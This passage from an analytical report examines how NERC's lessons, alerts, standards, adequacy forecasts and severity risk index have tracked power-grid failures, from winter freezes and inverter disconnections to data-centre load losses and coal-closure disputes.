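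The causes of the outages are better evidence of preparation. Freezing, which heating cables, insulation and windbreaks are meant to prevent, accounted for 18% of the outages with a known cause in January 2025, down from 44% in Uri. But milder weather would also lower that share, and owners had reported a cause for only 42% of the outages when FERC and NERC collected the data.

Other evidence is mixed. FERC and NERC's *System Performance Review of the January 2024 Arctic Storms* (2024) reports fewer outages than in past storms, "potentially" because of better winter preparation. Union of Concerned Scientists' *FERC and NERC Review of Winter Storm Gas Failures Lacks Transparency* objects that the review contained no figures on generator failures. MRO's *Generation Outages During Extreme Cold Weather* reports that outages in the January 2024 storm reached three times the seasonal average. NERC's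 *2025 Cold Weather Data Collection and Analysis Informational Filing* (2025) covers the first winter under EOP-012 and reports forced outages in line with past winters.

The absence of blackouts in early 2026 is even weaker evidence about power plants, because operators had help. The US Department of Energy issued 20 emergency orders during Fern, some of which let plants run beyond the limits in their environmental permits. Grid operators declared 26 energy emergencies, two of them at the last level before cutting off customers. Jim Robb, NERC's chief executive, called the storm "a near-miss event" in testimony to Congress, and noted that it was less cold than forecast and that school and business closures had reduced demand. Goggin (2026), a consultant who also testified, argued that coal and gas plants had again performed worse than expected.

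New England's transmission grid stayed reliable through the region's coldest winter in 20 years, according to ISO New England's *Winter 2025/2026 recap* (2026), although the grid's operator had asked for one of the emergency orders. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) records that Texas declared no grid emergency during that storm. Texas is also the clearest case of an improvement that followed a mandate. After Uri, the state made winter preparation mandatory and sent inspectors, who had made 4,079 visits to power plants and transmission sites by October 2025. Outages of gas, coal, nuclear, hydroelectric and battery plants exceeded 30,000 megawatts during Uri but stayed between about 8,000 and 10,000 megawatts in three storms in 2024 and 2025.

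A better test would compare how often the same plants failed at the same temperature before and after the rules changed. The method exists: *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries* (Murphy, Sowell and Apt, 2019) related outage rates to temperature for plants in the mid-Atlantic region. Until someone applies it to the storms since 2021, the safest conclusion is that preparation has improved and has probably reduced outages, though nobody has measured by how much. Robb is still cautious, warning in *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain* (Walton, November 2026) that the grid "continues to face serious reliability risks" in winter.

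### Solar plants and batteries that disconnect

The second case began on August 16, 2016, when smoke from the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused short circuits on transmission lines. Protective relays cleared each fault within a fraction of a second, as they should. But solar farms across the region cut their output by almost 1,200 megawatts while the lines connecting them to the grid were intact.

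NERC and the companies traced the loss mainly to two inverter responses. Some inverters misread the brief voltage distortion as a dangerous drop in frequency and disconnected at once. Others stopped producing power while the voltage was low, a response called momentary cessation, and were slow to resume. The manufacturers had designed both responses to protect equipment, and a single plant that behaved this way would have done the grid little harm.

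NERC published its findings in June 2017 and, in a Level 2 alert, asked owners to correct the frequency setting. In October another fire near Los Angeles, Canyon 2, caused faults that cut solar output by about 900 megawatts. This time NERC found no inverter that had disconnected because of a false frequency reading. The owners and manufacturers had fixed that problem in a few months without a rule. Momentary cessation still occurred, and some inverters disconnected for a new reason, a brief spike in voltage.

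NERC issued another alert in May 2018, and further disturbances followed. Solar farms near Odessa, Texas, lost more than 1,000 megawatts of output in May 2021. The larger Odessa event in June 2022 involved some of the same plants. In March and April 2022, batteries in California also disconnected during faults, for reasons NERC had already described in solar plants. These battery failures mattered more as batteries spread. Utility Dive reported, from NERC's review of grid performance in 2025, that storage was by then growing about as fast as solar power.

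Wind farms had similar trouble. NERC's November 2023 lesson describes one that lost 540 megawatts, as an example of an event "occurring frequently" across the grid. The reasons NERC lists for the repeats include wrong protection settings, badly maintained backup power supplies and earlier disconnections whose causes nobody had identified. Unidentified causes are a problem for a system built on sharing lessons, because an owner who does not know why its plant disconnected cannot tell which lesson applies.

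Many solar farm owners were also hard to reach, because NERC sends alerts to registered entities and for years most solar farms were too small to have to register. In November 2022, FERC told NERC to register plants with a capacity of about 20 megawatts or more that connect to the grid at 60 kilovolts or above.

In October 2023, FERC concluded that the existing standards did not deal adequately with inverters, and issued Order 901. The order directs NERC to write standards in four areas:

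- the data that plants must share with grid planners and operators;
- checks that computer models of the plants match their real behaviour;
- studies of how the grid will perform with large numbers of inverters;
- the performance of the plants themselves, including their ability to stay connected through a fault.

FERC set filing deadlines in November of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and wanted all the standards to be enforceable by 2030. In July 2025 it approved the standard that requires plants to stay connected, which exempts some existing plants whose hardware cannot meet the voltage requirements. Owners had more than six years of reports and alerts before Order 901. This voluntary phase had some effect, since at least one class of fault disappeared within months. But losses continued, and the 2022 Odessa event was more than twice the size of the 2016 event.

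### Data centres that drop off together

Large data centres have batteries and generators that take over when the supply from the grid is poor. On July 10, 2024, a transmission line in northern Virginia had a fault, and automatic equipment tried repeatedly to put the line back into service. The voltage in the area dipped six times in 82 seconds. Many data centres had controls that counted the dips and, after three within a minute, switched to backup power until someone reconnected the centre to the grid by hand. As a result, demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 megawatts.

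A sudden loss of demand raises voltage as well as frequency, because the lines are carrying less current. In Virginia, the rise was small enough that operators could handle it by switching off equipment that supports voltage. NERC described the event in a January 2025 incident review and warned that larger losses could follow as data centres grew. The general problem was already known. A lesson from April 2022 describes a fault after which a net total of about 1,300 megawatts of voltage-sensitive demand dropped off the grid.

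NERC followed the Virginia review with a Level 2 alert in September 2025, which recommended practices for connecting large customers and asked for data about them. Utilities' planning studies had not predicted the losses, NERC (2026) explained in making the case for a Level 3 alert. The replies showed that utilities generally lacked adequate procedures for the risks from data centres. They describe the state of the industry within months of the alert, so they do not show that the advice failed, but they persuaded NERC to go a step further. The Level 3 alert of May 4, 2026, sets out seven actions:

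1. Grid planners should collect detailed data from each data centre, including how fast its demand can change, how its backup supplies behave and whether it trains AI models, mines cryptocurrency or does something else.
2. They should study how much computing load an area can take before it becomes unstable, and which faults could make many data centres drop off at once.
3. They should repeat their studies when a data centre grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use.
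4. Owners of transmission lines should test a data centre before it enters service, where possible by raising and lowering its voltage by 10% while its computers are running.
5. Planners and line owners should correct weaknesses on the grid side that would disconnect data centres after an ordinary fault, and work with customers on staying connected.
6. Line owners should install recorders that capture a data centre's behaviour during a disturbance.
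7. Grid operators should set up direct communication with data centres, so that they can give instructions in an emergency.

NERC addressed all of this to planners, line owners and grid operators, because data centres were not registered entities. But the equipment that causes the problem belongs to the utilities' customers. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* reports that AI data centre operators typically do not have to share data about sharp swings in demand. A utility can refuse to connect a new customer that will not provide such data or pass the tests, but it has much less leverage over one that is already running.

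The 3,800-megawatt loss in Dominion's territory happened on July 22, before the replies were due. It was about two and a half times as large as the 2024 loss. Eleven weeks was too short for utilities to carry out the seven actions, so the event is poor evidence against the alert. It does show that the problem was growing faster than the response.

By then NERC was preparing binding rules. Its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) proposes a new class of registered entity, which under the draft criteria would cover computing sites that use 20 megawatts or more and connect at 60 kilovolts. FERC's order that July demanded mandatory standards for data centres, two years after the first major event involving them. The same step had taken seven years for inverters and more than ten for cold weather.

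### Are lessons enough when the fix is cheap?

The cost of fixing a problem explains much of this record. A company may leave a problem unfixed because it doesn't know about it or because it doesn't want to pay, and a lesson addresses only the first reason. Voluntary lessons should therefore work when the fix is cheap. When the fix is expensive, the company bears the whole cost while most of the benefit goes to everyone else on the grid, and only a rule with penalties will make most companies act.

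The frequency setting in solar inverters fits this well. The alert explained how to change the controls, and the problem was gone by the next large fire. Some improvements in winter operations fit too. Before the storms of January 2025, one large coordinator in the Southeast began holding calls with its counterparts five days ahead, and coordinators in the region spoke daily during the storms. Its error in forecasting peak demand fell from 4.7% in Elliott to 0.5%, after changes that included adding wind speed to its model. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, reduced its error from 4.25% to 2.73% after getting its long-term and short-term forecasters to work together. Both drew on experience from earlier storms, and the changes required no new power plant. Milder weather may also have made demand easier to predict.

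Freeze protection fits the other half of the argument. Owners had advice in 1989 and again in 2011, and large numbers of plants still froze in 2021. Cost alone does not explain why. During Uri the wholesale price of electricity in Texas stood at its cap of $9,000 a megawatt-hour for days, so a single day's output from a 500-megawatt plant was worth over $100 million. An owner who had expected such a week would have paid for a good deal of insulation. But severe freezes in Texas had come about ten years apart, and owners can easily put off spending that may never bring a benefit. They seem to weigh the cost against what they expect to gain soon, so even a modest job can look expensive.

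The other inverter faults fit the argument less well. Many were also caused by settings, which are cheap to change, but they persisted for years. An owner often needed the manufacturer's help to learn what its settings were, and might discover a fault only when the plant disconnected. Some owners never received the alerts. So a cheap fix also has to be easy to find, and the advice has to reach whoever can make it. NERC's alerts about data centres went to utilities, but the utilities' customers controlled the equipment. Changing a setting may let a data centre stay connected through more voltage dips, but its owner would then accept some risk to its computers for the sake of the grid.

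Mandatory standards have limits too, because they take years to write and set only a minimum. During Elliott, Knoxville, Tennessee, spent about 25 hours in total below the temperature for which the standard would require a plant there to prepare. Owners can therefore still choose whether to follow engineers' advice to prepare for worse than the minimum. Lessons and alerts also supply much of the evidence for NERC's standards. The objection to relying on lessons and alerts is the delay. Thirteen years passed between the Texas freeze of 2011 and EOP-012 taking effect, and two of the worst winter failures on record happened in between.

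The replies to the data-centre alert, due on August 3, 2026, could provide a more direct test. NERC asked companies to rate the work each action would take as low, significant or "cumbersome". It also asked whether they already take the action, plan to start (and in which year), or have no plans to. If the argument is right, companies should be putting off the actions they rate as the most work. The ratings may be unreliable, because a company that does not intend to act has a reason to exaggerate the effort. NERC could check them by asking the same companies in two years what they had done.

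## Seasonal and long-term forecasts of electricity shortfalls

NERC's lessons and alerts deal mostly with equipment that fails or operates incorrectly. Customers can also lose power when all the equipment works but there is too little of it to meet demand. NERC cannot order anyone to build a power plant, so its main tool against shortages is warning others early enough for them to act. It publishes a summer assessment each May, a winter assessment each November, and a Long-Term Reliability Assessment that covers the next ten years.

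### Who supplies the figures and who checks them

NERC divides the North American grid into 23 assessment areas. In each area, utilities and grid operators forecast demand and list the plants they expect to open and close. The regional entities collect these figures and pass them to NERC. A subcommittee that includes industry planners reviews them with NERC's staff, a larger technical committee reviews the draft assessment, and NERC's board accepts the final version. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) came out at the end of January 2026, but most of its data were from July 2025. The same subcommittee, the regional entities and NERC's staff also use the areas' projections to prepare seasonal reports, such as NERC's *2025–2026 Winter Reliability Assessment* (2025).

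In its long-term assessment, NERC assumes that new plants will open on schedule, old ones will close as proposed, and equipment will break down about as often as in the past. Each demand forecast assumes average peak weather, and actual demand is as likely to be above the forecast as below it. NERC calls the results projections rather than predictions because they describe what would happen if current plans did not change.

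The companies that supply the figures also have interests in the result. A utility that earns a return on new plants may gain from a high demand forecast, while a grid operator may not want its area to look badly run. When FERC reviewed NERC's work in 2010, it supported having NERC judge the industry's data and assumptions more independently.

### Reserve margin and its limits

The oldest measure of adequacy is the reserve margin, which is available generating capacity minus peak demand, divided by peak demand. Suppose an area has 115 gigawatts (GW) of capacity and expects a peak of 100 GW. Its reserve margin is (115 − 100) ÷ 100, or 15%.

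Now suppose a heatwave pushes the peak to 107 GW on a day when 10 GW of plants are out of service. The area has only 105 GW available, so its operators have to find 2 GW elsewhere or cut off some customers. The margin would have covered either problem alone, with 8 GW to spare in the heat or 5 GW with the outages. But extreme weather often brings both at once, because it raises demand and strains power plants.

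Regulators and grid operators set a target for the margin, usually by working out how much capacity would keep shortages to about one day in ten years. Several southeastern areas use 15%. The target for PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, rises from 18.6% in 2026 to 26.3% in 2030.

PJM (2026) expects to have 182,426 megawatts of capacity this winter against a peak of about 147,500, a margin of 24%. Average exports of about 3,200 megawatts to neighbouring grids reduce the margin to 21%. NERC has warned that demand in extreme cold can exceed forecasts by as much as 25%, the American Public Power Association reported. In PJM that would mean a peak of about 184,400 megawatts, which is more than its total capacity even if no plants failed. This illustrates the upper end of NERC's range and is not a forecast for PJM.

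Using a margin also assumes that capacity is equally dependable at every hour. Capacity is the power a plant can produce at a given moment, while energy is what it delivers over time. In its 2010 review, FERC considered the margin acceptable for grids that relied mainly on coal, nuclear and gas plants. But it pointed out that on a grid with a lot of wind, solar or hydropower without large reservoirs, the margin could look healthy when there was already a problem. FERC directed NERC to plan a method that would assess energy as well as capacity.

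John Moura, who directs NERC's reliability assessments, told reporters that winter demand typically peaks at around 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., when solar output is close to zero. Four-hour batteries can help with one such peak, but they may not recharge fully between peaks during a cold snap that lasts for days. POWER Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources* reports Moura's comments.

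FERC's confidence in gas plants now looks too high. Gas plants usually depend on pipelines, and in severe cold they compete for fuel with households that need heating. *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold* (The Times Leader, 2026) reports that households have priority on interstate pipelines. Most gas plants in the Pacific Northwest cannot switch to another fuel. The calculated margin may still count a plant at full value after it has lost its gas supply.

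Planners try to correct for this by discounting each type of plant. ERCOT used to count a solar farm at its average output during past peaks. It now counts how much extra demand the farm could support without making shortages more likely. This lowered the capacity credited to solar in Texas, because the risk of a shortage has shifted to the evening. Discounting makes the margin more realistic, but the margin still cannot show how long or how large a shortage would be.

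### Counting hours and energy

Planners estimate the length and size of shortages by simulating an area's grid hour by hour through many possible years, each with its own weather and breakdowns. They average two quantities over the simulated years. Loss-of-load hours are the expected number of hours a year in which supply falls short of demand. Expected unserved energy is the expected amount of electricity, in megawatt-hours, that customers would want but not get in those hours. To compare large and small areas, NERC divides this amount by the area's total annual demand and expresses the result in parts per million.

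Take the area with a 100 GW peak again, and suppose that it uses 500 million megawatt-hours a year. Planners simulate ten equally likely years (a real study would use far more):

| Simulated years | Shortage | Hours | Unserved energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight years | None | 0 | 0 |
| One year with a heatwave | 2 GW for 4 hours | 4 | 8,000 MWh |
| One year with a cold snap | 6 GW for 7 hours | 7 | 42,000 MWh |
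| Average over the ten years | | 1.1 | 5,000 MWh |

The area averages 1.1 loss-of-load hours a year. Its expected unserved energy is 5,000 megawatt-hours a year, or 10 parts per million of annual demand. The cold snap lasts less than twice as long as the heatwave but leaves more than five times as much demand unmet, a difference that a count of hours would not show. The averages also don't show that eight of the ten years have no shortage at all.

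NERC uses these measures, along with the official targets, to give each area one of three labels:

| Label | Loss-of-load hours a year | Unserved energy, parts per million | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Below 0.1 | Below 2 | Enough supply even in plausible extreme conditions |
| Elevated | 0.1 to 2.4 | 2 to 20 | Meets official targets but could fall short in extreme conditions |
| High | Above 2.4 | Above 20 | Exceeds a threshold, or misses an official target, on current plans |

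Exceeding one threshold is enough for the higher label. The area in the example is at elevated risk on both measures.

The 2.4-hour figure comes from spreading 24 hours of shortage over ten years. It is looser than the traditional target, which usually counts any day with a shortage, however brief. An area with one three-hour shortage every five years would average only 0.6 hours a year, well below NERC's limit, but would have twice as many days with shortages as the traditional target allows.

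The labels also depend on judgement. NERC's simulations showed almost no unserved energy in New England, New York or the central area run by the Southwest Power Pool, but NERC still listed all three as having problems because of other studies and scenarios. In WECC-Basin, an area centred on Utah, the simulation gave 3 loss-of-load hours for 2027, which is above the limit for high risk, but POWER Magazine shows the area as elevated until 2029. NERC explains that when the measures conflict, meeting the official target takes precedence. The labels cover every year from 2026 to 2030, but NERC simulated only 2027 and 2029, as Moura and Hegerle (2026) told FERC in *Long-Term Reliability Assessment*.

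NERC was slow to give energy this much weight. It ran the simulations only every other year until the 2025 edition, when it made them annual and began basing its ratings on the results, about fifteen years after FERC's direction.

### What NERC forecast in 2026

In its long-term assessment published in January 2026, NERC found that 13 of the 23 areas face problems meeting demand for electricity. Five reach high risk by 2030, including MISO, which operates a grid that runs from the upper Midwest to Louisiana.

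| Area | High risk from | Reserve margin in 2029 (target) | Loss-of-load hours in 2029 | Unserved energy in 2029, parts per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISO | Winter 2028 | 8.6% (8.5%) | 6.61 | 42.39 |
| PJM | 2029 | 18.9% (23.9%) | 9.97 | 65.50 |
| ERCOT | 2029 | 30.8% (13.8%) | 3.64 | 18.84 |
| WECC-Basin | 2029 | 19.7% (12.4%) | 310 | 2,250 |
| WECC-Northwest | 2029 | 19.1% (15.8%) | 85 | 36.64 |

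The margins are for summer, except in the Northwest, where demand peaks in winter. Only PJM misses its target for that season in 2029. ERCOT has more than twice the margin it needs but is still at high risk, because shortages would occur when solar output is low or extreme weather has disabled other plants. MISO narrowly meets its summer target but falls short in winter.

The table also shows why NERC needs both measures. The Northwest would have over eight times as many hours of shortage as PJM but barely half as much unserved energy relative to its demand. Dividing unserved energy by hours of shortage gives the average depth of a shortage, about 6% of average demand in PJM and 0.4% in the Northwest. A grid operator can often cover a 0.4% shortage by buying power or asking large customers to cut back. But some of the difference between the two areas may arise because each area's planners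 use their own methods and assumptions, which NERC acknowledges affect the results.

Growing demand explains much of the worsening outlook. NERC projected that the summer peak would grow by 224 GW over ten years, 69% more than it had projected a year earlier, with new data centres accounting for most of the growth in electricity demand. At least 390 of nearly 900 transmission projects are also behind their original schedules.

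The seasonal outlook, by contrast, has improved. NERC published its *2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* on May 19, 2026. According to *The power grid passed its report card but read the fine print*, a commentary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, every area had enough capacity for a normal summer peak, and the number of areas at elevated risk fell from six to three. Energy Central, an industry website, lists the three as New England, Saskatchewan and the Northwest. It also reports more than 58 GW of new capacity since the previous summer, including 16.4 GW of solar and 14.7 GW of batteries.

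NERC published its assessment for winter 2026–27 on November 18. According to Skinner, in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*, no area is at high risk, but Québec, Canada's Maritime provinces and parts of the US Southeast are at elevated risk. Demand will probably rise in 21 of the 23 areas. The remaining concerns are largely about getting fuel and power where they are needed. Walton (2026), in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*, names parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England where limits on pipelines or power lines could cause shortages in extreme weather. In its own winter outlook, FERC counted 75 GW of net new capacity in a year and noted that the owners of 15 ageing coal plants had put off closing them.

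The seasonal forecasts can be good while the long-term one is bad because they cover different periods. A seasonal report covers plants that already exist or are about to open. The long-term report covers later years, for which companies have announced plant closures and new data centres but have often not yet committed to the plants that will replace the closed ones or supply the data centres. Its later years therefore tend to look worse than its early ones, and some of the gap will close as developers sign agreements. However, Larson (2026), in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question*, reports that analysts warn the improvement is only temporary because of data-centre demand later in the decade.

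### How well the warnings match what happens

Before the winter of 2025–26, NERC forecast that peak demand would be 20 GW higher than the previous winter, while resources had grown by only 9.4 GW, as Utility Dive reported. It expected every area to have enough electricity for a normal peak, but warned that several might fall short in extreme weather. Winter Storm Fern then brought extreme weather, and grid operators got through it without ordering blackouts.

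This should not be counted as a false alarm, because the system ran "very close to the edge" during Fern, according to Power Magazine. Operators had help from the federal emergency orders and, as Howland reported, from power sent between regions. But a blackout would also have fitted NERC's warning. An elevated rating means that an area will probably have enough power in normal weather but may not in extreme weather, so hardly any single winter could prove it wrong.

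The same is true of high ratings, though less obviously. Suppose five areas each have a one in ten chance of a shortage in a given year, which is about what the traditional target allows. If those chances were independent, there would be a 59% chance (0.9^5) that none of the five had a shortage that year. Even a perfectly accurate forecast would therefore be followed, more often than not, by a year without a shortage. The chances are not independent, because one storm can affect several areas, so quiet years would be more common than this calculation suggests and bad years would be worse.

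A warning can also lead people to prevent the shortfall it forecasts. The retirements NERC expected over ten years fell by about 10 GW, to 105 GW, between the 2024 and 2025 editions. In 2025 FERC approved faster procedures for connecting new plants in three large areas. If fewer retirements and faster connections avert a shortage in 2029, the forecast will look wrong even though it may have helped bring about those changes.

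NERC could avoid both problems by checking the inputs to its forecasts. Blackouts are rare, but NERC can see every year how much demand grew, how many planned plants opened and how many old ones closed. Comparing these figures with each area's forecasts from three or five years earlier would soon show which areas habitually overestimate demand or count on plants that never open. It would also be fairer to the forecasters than judging them by whether a blackout followed, which depends partly on luck, such as how cold the winter was.

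NERC's forecasts of growth in winter peak demand have risen sharply. Its 2023 long-term forecast projected growth of 92 GW over ten years. The 2024 forecast raised this to 149 GW, and the 2025 forecast to 245 GW, more than two and a half times the 2023 figure. Each forecast covers a slightly later decade, but that can explain only a small part of the increase. Either the early forecasts were much too low or the latest is too high.

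NERC's forecasts also cover only some of the ways a grid can fail. Wyoming had far more generation than it needed when it blacked out in November 2025, and the trouble in Dominion's territory in July 2026 was a sudden loss of demand. Either kind of event can happen in an area with a normal adequacy rating.

#### The dispute over the Midwest

NERC's 2024 edition put MISO at high risk as early as 2025. MISO's independent market monitor, which reviews the conduct of its electricity markets, disputed the rating, and NERC lowered it to elevated in 2025. Part of the dispute was about how to count capacity. Planners can count each plant at its full rated output and set a high target, or discount each plant for likely breakdowns and set a lower one. Both methods work, but discounting the plants while keeping the high target counts the breakdowns twice. In the earlier example, a fleet of 115 GW exactly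 meets a 15% target. If planners discount the fleet to 105 GW but leave the target alone, the margin drops to 5% and the area appears to be 10 GW short, even though its power plants haven't changed.

An error like this can get through several layers of review because both figures look reasonable on their own. The error also shows the value of publishing the margin and target behind each label, since outsiders could check the arithmetic and object.

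The 2025 edition rates MISO as normal for 2026, elevated for 2027 and high from winter 2028. The high rating may not hold, for reasons that NERC gives. MISO assumed 14 GW of retirements that may not happen by 2029. The figures also left out plants in a new fast-track programme, which FERC approved too late for the modelling. If those plants open on time, they could add about 8.6 GW of winter capacity by 2028–29, enough to cover the 7 GW winter shortfall that NERC shows. According to a later headline in Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*, MISO's outlook has improved as forecast additions outpace growth in demand. NERC plans to include the fast-track projects and demand forecasts from July 2026 in its 2026 edition.

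#### How many data centres will arrive

Demand forecasts were steadier when they depended mostly on population, weather and the economy. A single data centre can now use as much power as a city, and its developer can delay, move or cancel it. NERC tries to exclude speculative projects by counting only those with firm development commitments. Moura described this to reporters as "taking quite a bit of a haircut" from the total that developers propose.

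Much uncertainty remains. After NERC collected its data, PJM and ERCOT revised their forecasts. Some large projects expected in the next few years had slowed or failed to appear, while requests to connect in later years continued to rise. NERC did not use the revisions, and it acknowledges that lower demand forecasts could shrink the shortages it projected. Delaying projects by two or three years could lower an area's rating from high to elevated risk without changing long-term demand forecasts.

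The forecast for Texas also depends heavily on the rules for these customers. A state law of June 2025 lets ERCOT order large new users to cut their consumption before and during a grid emergency, so ERCOT counts their demand as something it can switch off. These and similar arrangements contribute 13.3 GW to its resources for summer 2026, up from 2.7 GW in the previous edition, and 53.1 GW by 2030. This is why ERCOT's margin stays around 30% although it expects its peak to grow by more than 60% between 2026 and 2035. ERCOT will have that margin only if data centres disconnect when it tells them to. If thousands of megawatts of them disconnect too quickly, ERCOT could instead have a sudden surplus of power, as happened in Virginia.

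### The argument over closing power plants

NERC's forecasts have become evidence in a political dispute over whether old power plants, particularly coal plants, should be allowed to close. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the US Department of Energy can order a plant to keep running in an emergency. POWER Magazine reported that the department issued 27 such orders between May 2025 and the end of January 2026. Many of the January orders were short ones that grid operators or utilities had requested for a winter storm. But in December 2025 the department stopped more than 2 GW of coal plants in Indiana, Washington and Colorado from closing.

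The Washington case involves a plant at Centralia. In what appears to be its order, the department cited NERC's winter assessment and a consultancy's estimate that the region needs nearly 9,000 megawatts of new capacity by 2030 but has only 3,000 in active development. The State of Washington has challenged the order and asked for a stay. According to a Utility Dive headline, the department has argued in litigation over its orders for coal plants that an emergency need not be imminent.

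NERC's assessments only partially support the department. NERC put the Northwest at elevated risk for that winter, but it expected every area to have enough power for a normal peak. Its long-term assessment rated the Northwest as normal until 2029. These findings are a reason to plan for replacements and perhaps to delay some closures. NERC did not design its labels to determine whether such findings legally amount to an emergency.

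Parts of the industry also use the forecasts to press for changes in policy. After the 2025–26 winter assessment, Jim Matheson, who heads NRECA, the association of rural electric cooperatives, said in its *Surging Power Demand May Strain Parts of U.S. Grid This Winter* that new resources were not keeping up and called for "smart energy policies that keep the lights on". Energy Bad Boys, a newsletter that favours coal, claimed in *NERC* that nearly half of Americans would soon be at high risk of rolling blackouts, and blamed rising demand, coal closures and "unreliable" wind, solar and batteries.

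An area at NERC's "high risk" threshold of 20 parts per million would still deliver 99.998% of the electricity its customers wanted in an average year. The label does not mean that blackouts are likely in any given year, but the risk still matters because the missing 0.002% could come as several hours without heating during a storm.

Other critics think NERC overstates the danger. Brooks (2026), in *A preliminary review of seasonal capacity supply*, found that NERC's assumptions about future generation looked lower than those in other forecasts, and that margins were shrinking mainly because demand was growing. In March, the consultancy Grid Strategies published a fuller study, *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*. In it, Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) argue that the risk may be less severe than NERC found, because it gives too little weight to plants that will probably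 connect and to power from neighbouring regions, and because demand forecasts can be too high.

NERC's own report supports much of this, since it acknowledges the missing fast-track plants and the uncertain data centres. The argument about neighbouring regions is harder to assess. Transfers helped in early 2026, but a region can share only the power it does not need, and a storm can leave several regions short on the same night. Critics also have to allow for delays. NERC lists local opposition, permits, supply chains and financing among the reasons planned projects in PJM stall.

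NERC's position lies between the two camps. Moura said the assessment shows a "risk trajectory—not certainties", and that people should not read it as an indictment of the areas with poor ratings. But NERC recommends that regulators keep closure plans flexible, speed up new plants and have ways to keep an old plant running when reliability depends on it. It does not treat coal as a dependable remedy, and Moura told reporters that although a coal plant's stockpile protects it from fuel supply interruptions, the piles can freeze and the ageing units break down more often in winter.

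NERC's figures suggest that different regions need different policies. Over ten years, it expects summer demand to grow by 224 GW and plants totalling 105 GW to retire, so keeping every old plant open would not be enough. In MISO, though, the uncertain retirements total twice the projected winter shortfall, so delaying some of them could close the gap until new plants are ready. Texas has instead made it possible to cut off new data centres in an emergency, which puts more of the risk on the customers who created the need for extra capacity.

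## How the State of Reliability report measures past performance

Every June, NERC publishes a *State of Reliability* report, which covers the whole bulk power system over the previous calendar year. NERC's event analyses each cover a single disturbance, so they can establish why a particular line tripped but not whether lines trip more often than they used to. The annual report can show such a trend, though it often cannot explain it. NERC also uses the report to judge whether earlier efforts to reduce risks have worked. The figures describe the industry as a whole and do not rate individual companies.

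### Where the figures come from

Companies must contribute to three of the main databases behind the report. Two other sources depend on voluntary reporting.

| Source | What it records | Is reporting mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission Availability Data System | Outages of power lines and transformers | Yes |
| Generating Availability Data System | Breakdowns and reduced output at power plants above a certain size | Yes in the United States, no in Canada |
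| Misoperation Information Data Analysis System | Failures of protective equipment to work as intended | Yes |
| NERC's event database | Companies' reports on events | No |
| A working group of the engineers' association IEEE | How many customers lost power, and for how long | No |

A misoperation occurs when, for example, protective equipment fails to disconnect a faulty line or disconnects a sound one. Regional entities publish their own versions of the annual report. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* draws on the same three mandatory databases and adds a database on customers who cut their demand when asked.

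Mandatory figures depend less on companies' willingness to report, but they cover only what NERC has thought to ask for. NERC began collecting performance data from solar farms in 2024, eight years after the Blue Cut fire, and that year it required the data only from farms larger than 100 megawatts.

### The indicators and the severity risk index

NERC calculates more than a dozen indicators from these data. NERC's web page *Severity Risk Index (SRI)* lists them under numbers up to M-17. Some measure harm to customers, and others measure weaknesses that have not yet harmed anyone.

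| Indicator | What it measures |
|---|---|
| M-2 | Transmission-related events in which customers lost power |
| M-4 | How strongly the grid corrects its frequency in the seconds after losing a large power plant |
| M-8 | Occasions when operators exceeded a limit meant to prevent instability or a cascade |
| M-9 | Misoperations of protective equipment |
| M-11 | Energy emergencies, in the most serious of which operators are cutting off customers or about to |
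| M-12 to M-15 | Line outages due to failed equipment or human error |

NERC also combines losses of demand, transmission and generation into one daily score, the severity risk index. Its committees endorsed the first version in 2010. They chose to score days because NERC had no consistent way of assigning every outage to an event. NERC's *Severity Risk Index Enhancements* (2020) gives the formula, which amounts to this:

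SRI = 1,000 × (0.6 × R × L + 0.3 × T + 0.1 × G)

- L is the share of demand lost because of trouble on transmission lines or at power plants. NERC estimates it from the number of customers who lost power.
- R lowers the score when power returns quickly. It is 0.25 if the average interruption lasted less than 50 minutes, 0.5 from 50 to 100 minutes, 0.75 from 100 to 200, and 1 for anything longer.
- T is the share of transmission capacity that suffered a lasting outage beginning that day.
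- G is the share of conventional generating capacity that broke down that day.

A score of 1,000 would mean that the grid had lost every line, every plant and all its demand, and had not recovered quickly. The highest score from 2020 to 2024 was 26.09, on February 15, 2021, during Winter Storm Uri. NERC published the three components of that score, which can be used to calculate the losses. The table uses R = 1 because many interruptions in Texas lasted for hours or days.

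| Component | Share lost | Multiplied by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 3.3% | 600 | 19.77 |
| Transmission | 0.26% | 300 | 0.78 |
| Generation | 5.54% | 100 | 5.54 |
| Total | | | 26.09 |

An average day in 2024 scored 1.35. The subcommittee that maintains the index regards days below 5 as generally having little impact, and only five days in those five years scored above that. The blackout of August 2003 cut off power to roughly 15% of the population of the United States and Canada, so it would have scored around 90 for lost demand alone.

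The index works well for identifying bad days but poorly for comparing years. NERC adds up the daily scores, and the total for 2021 was 536.6, only 9% above the 493.0 for 2024, although 2021 included Uri and 2024 had almost no deliberate power cuts to customers. The totals are so close because they mostly measure routine breakdowns. Generation has the smallest weight in the formula, yet it contributed 77% of the 2024 total, because power plants break down every day and the bulk power system seldom interrupts customers' power.

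The component with the largest weight, lost demand, is based on figures that utilities supply voluntarily. It counts customers rather than the power they use, so a data centre counts the same as a house. A data centre that switches to backup power may not count at all. The generation component, G, leaves out wind and solar farms. The sudden losses of solar output and data-centre demand that have worried NERC most in recent years would therefore barely change the index.

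NERC separately counts extreme days, when losses exceed the 95th percentile for that season over the previous four years. If performance had not changed, about 5% of days, or 18 a year, would qualify. In 2024 there were 19 extreme days for transmission, about as many as expected, and 26 for generation, up from 14 the year before. Five of the 26 came from a single spell of winter storms, which weakens the rise as evidence of a general decline.

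### What NERC found about 2025

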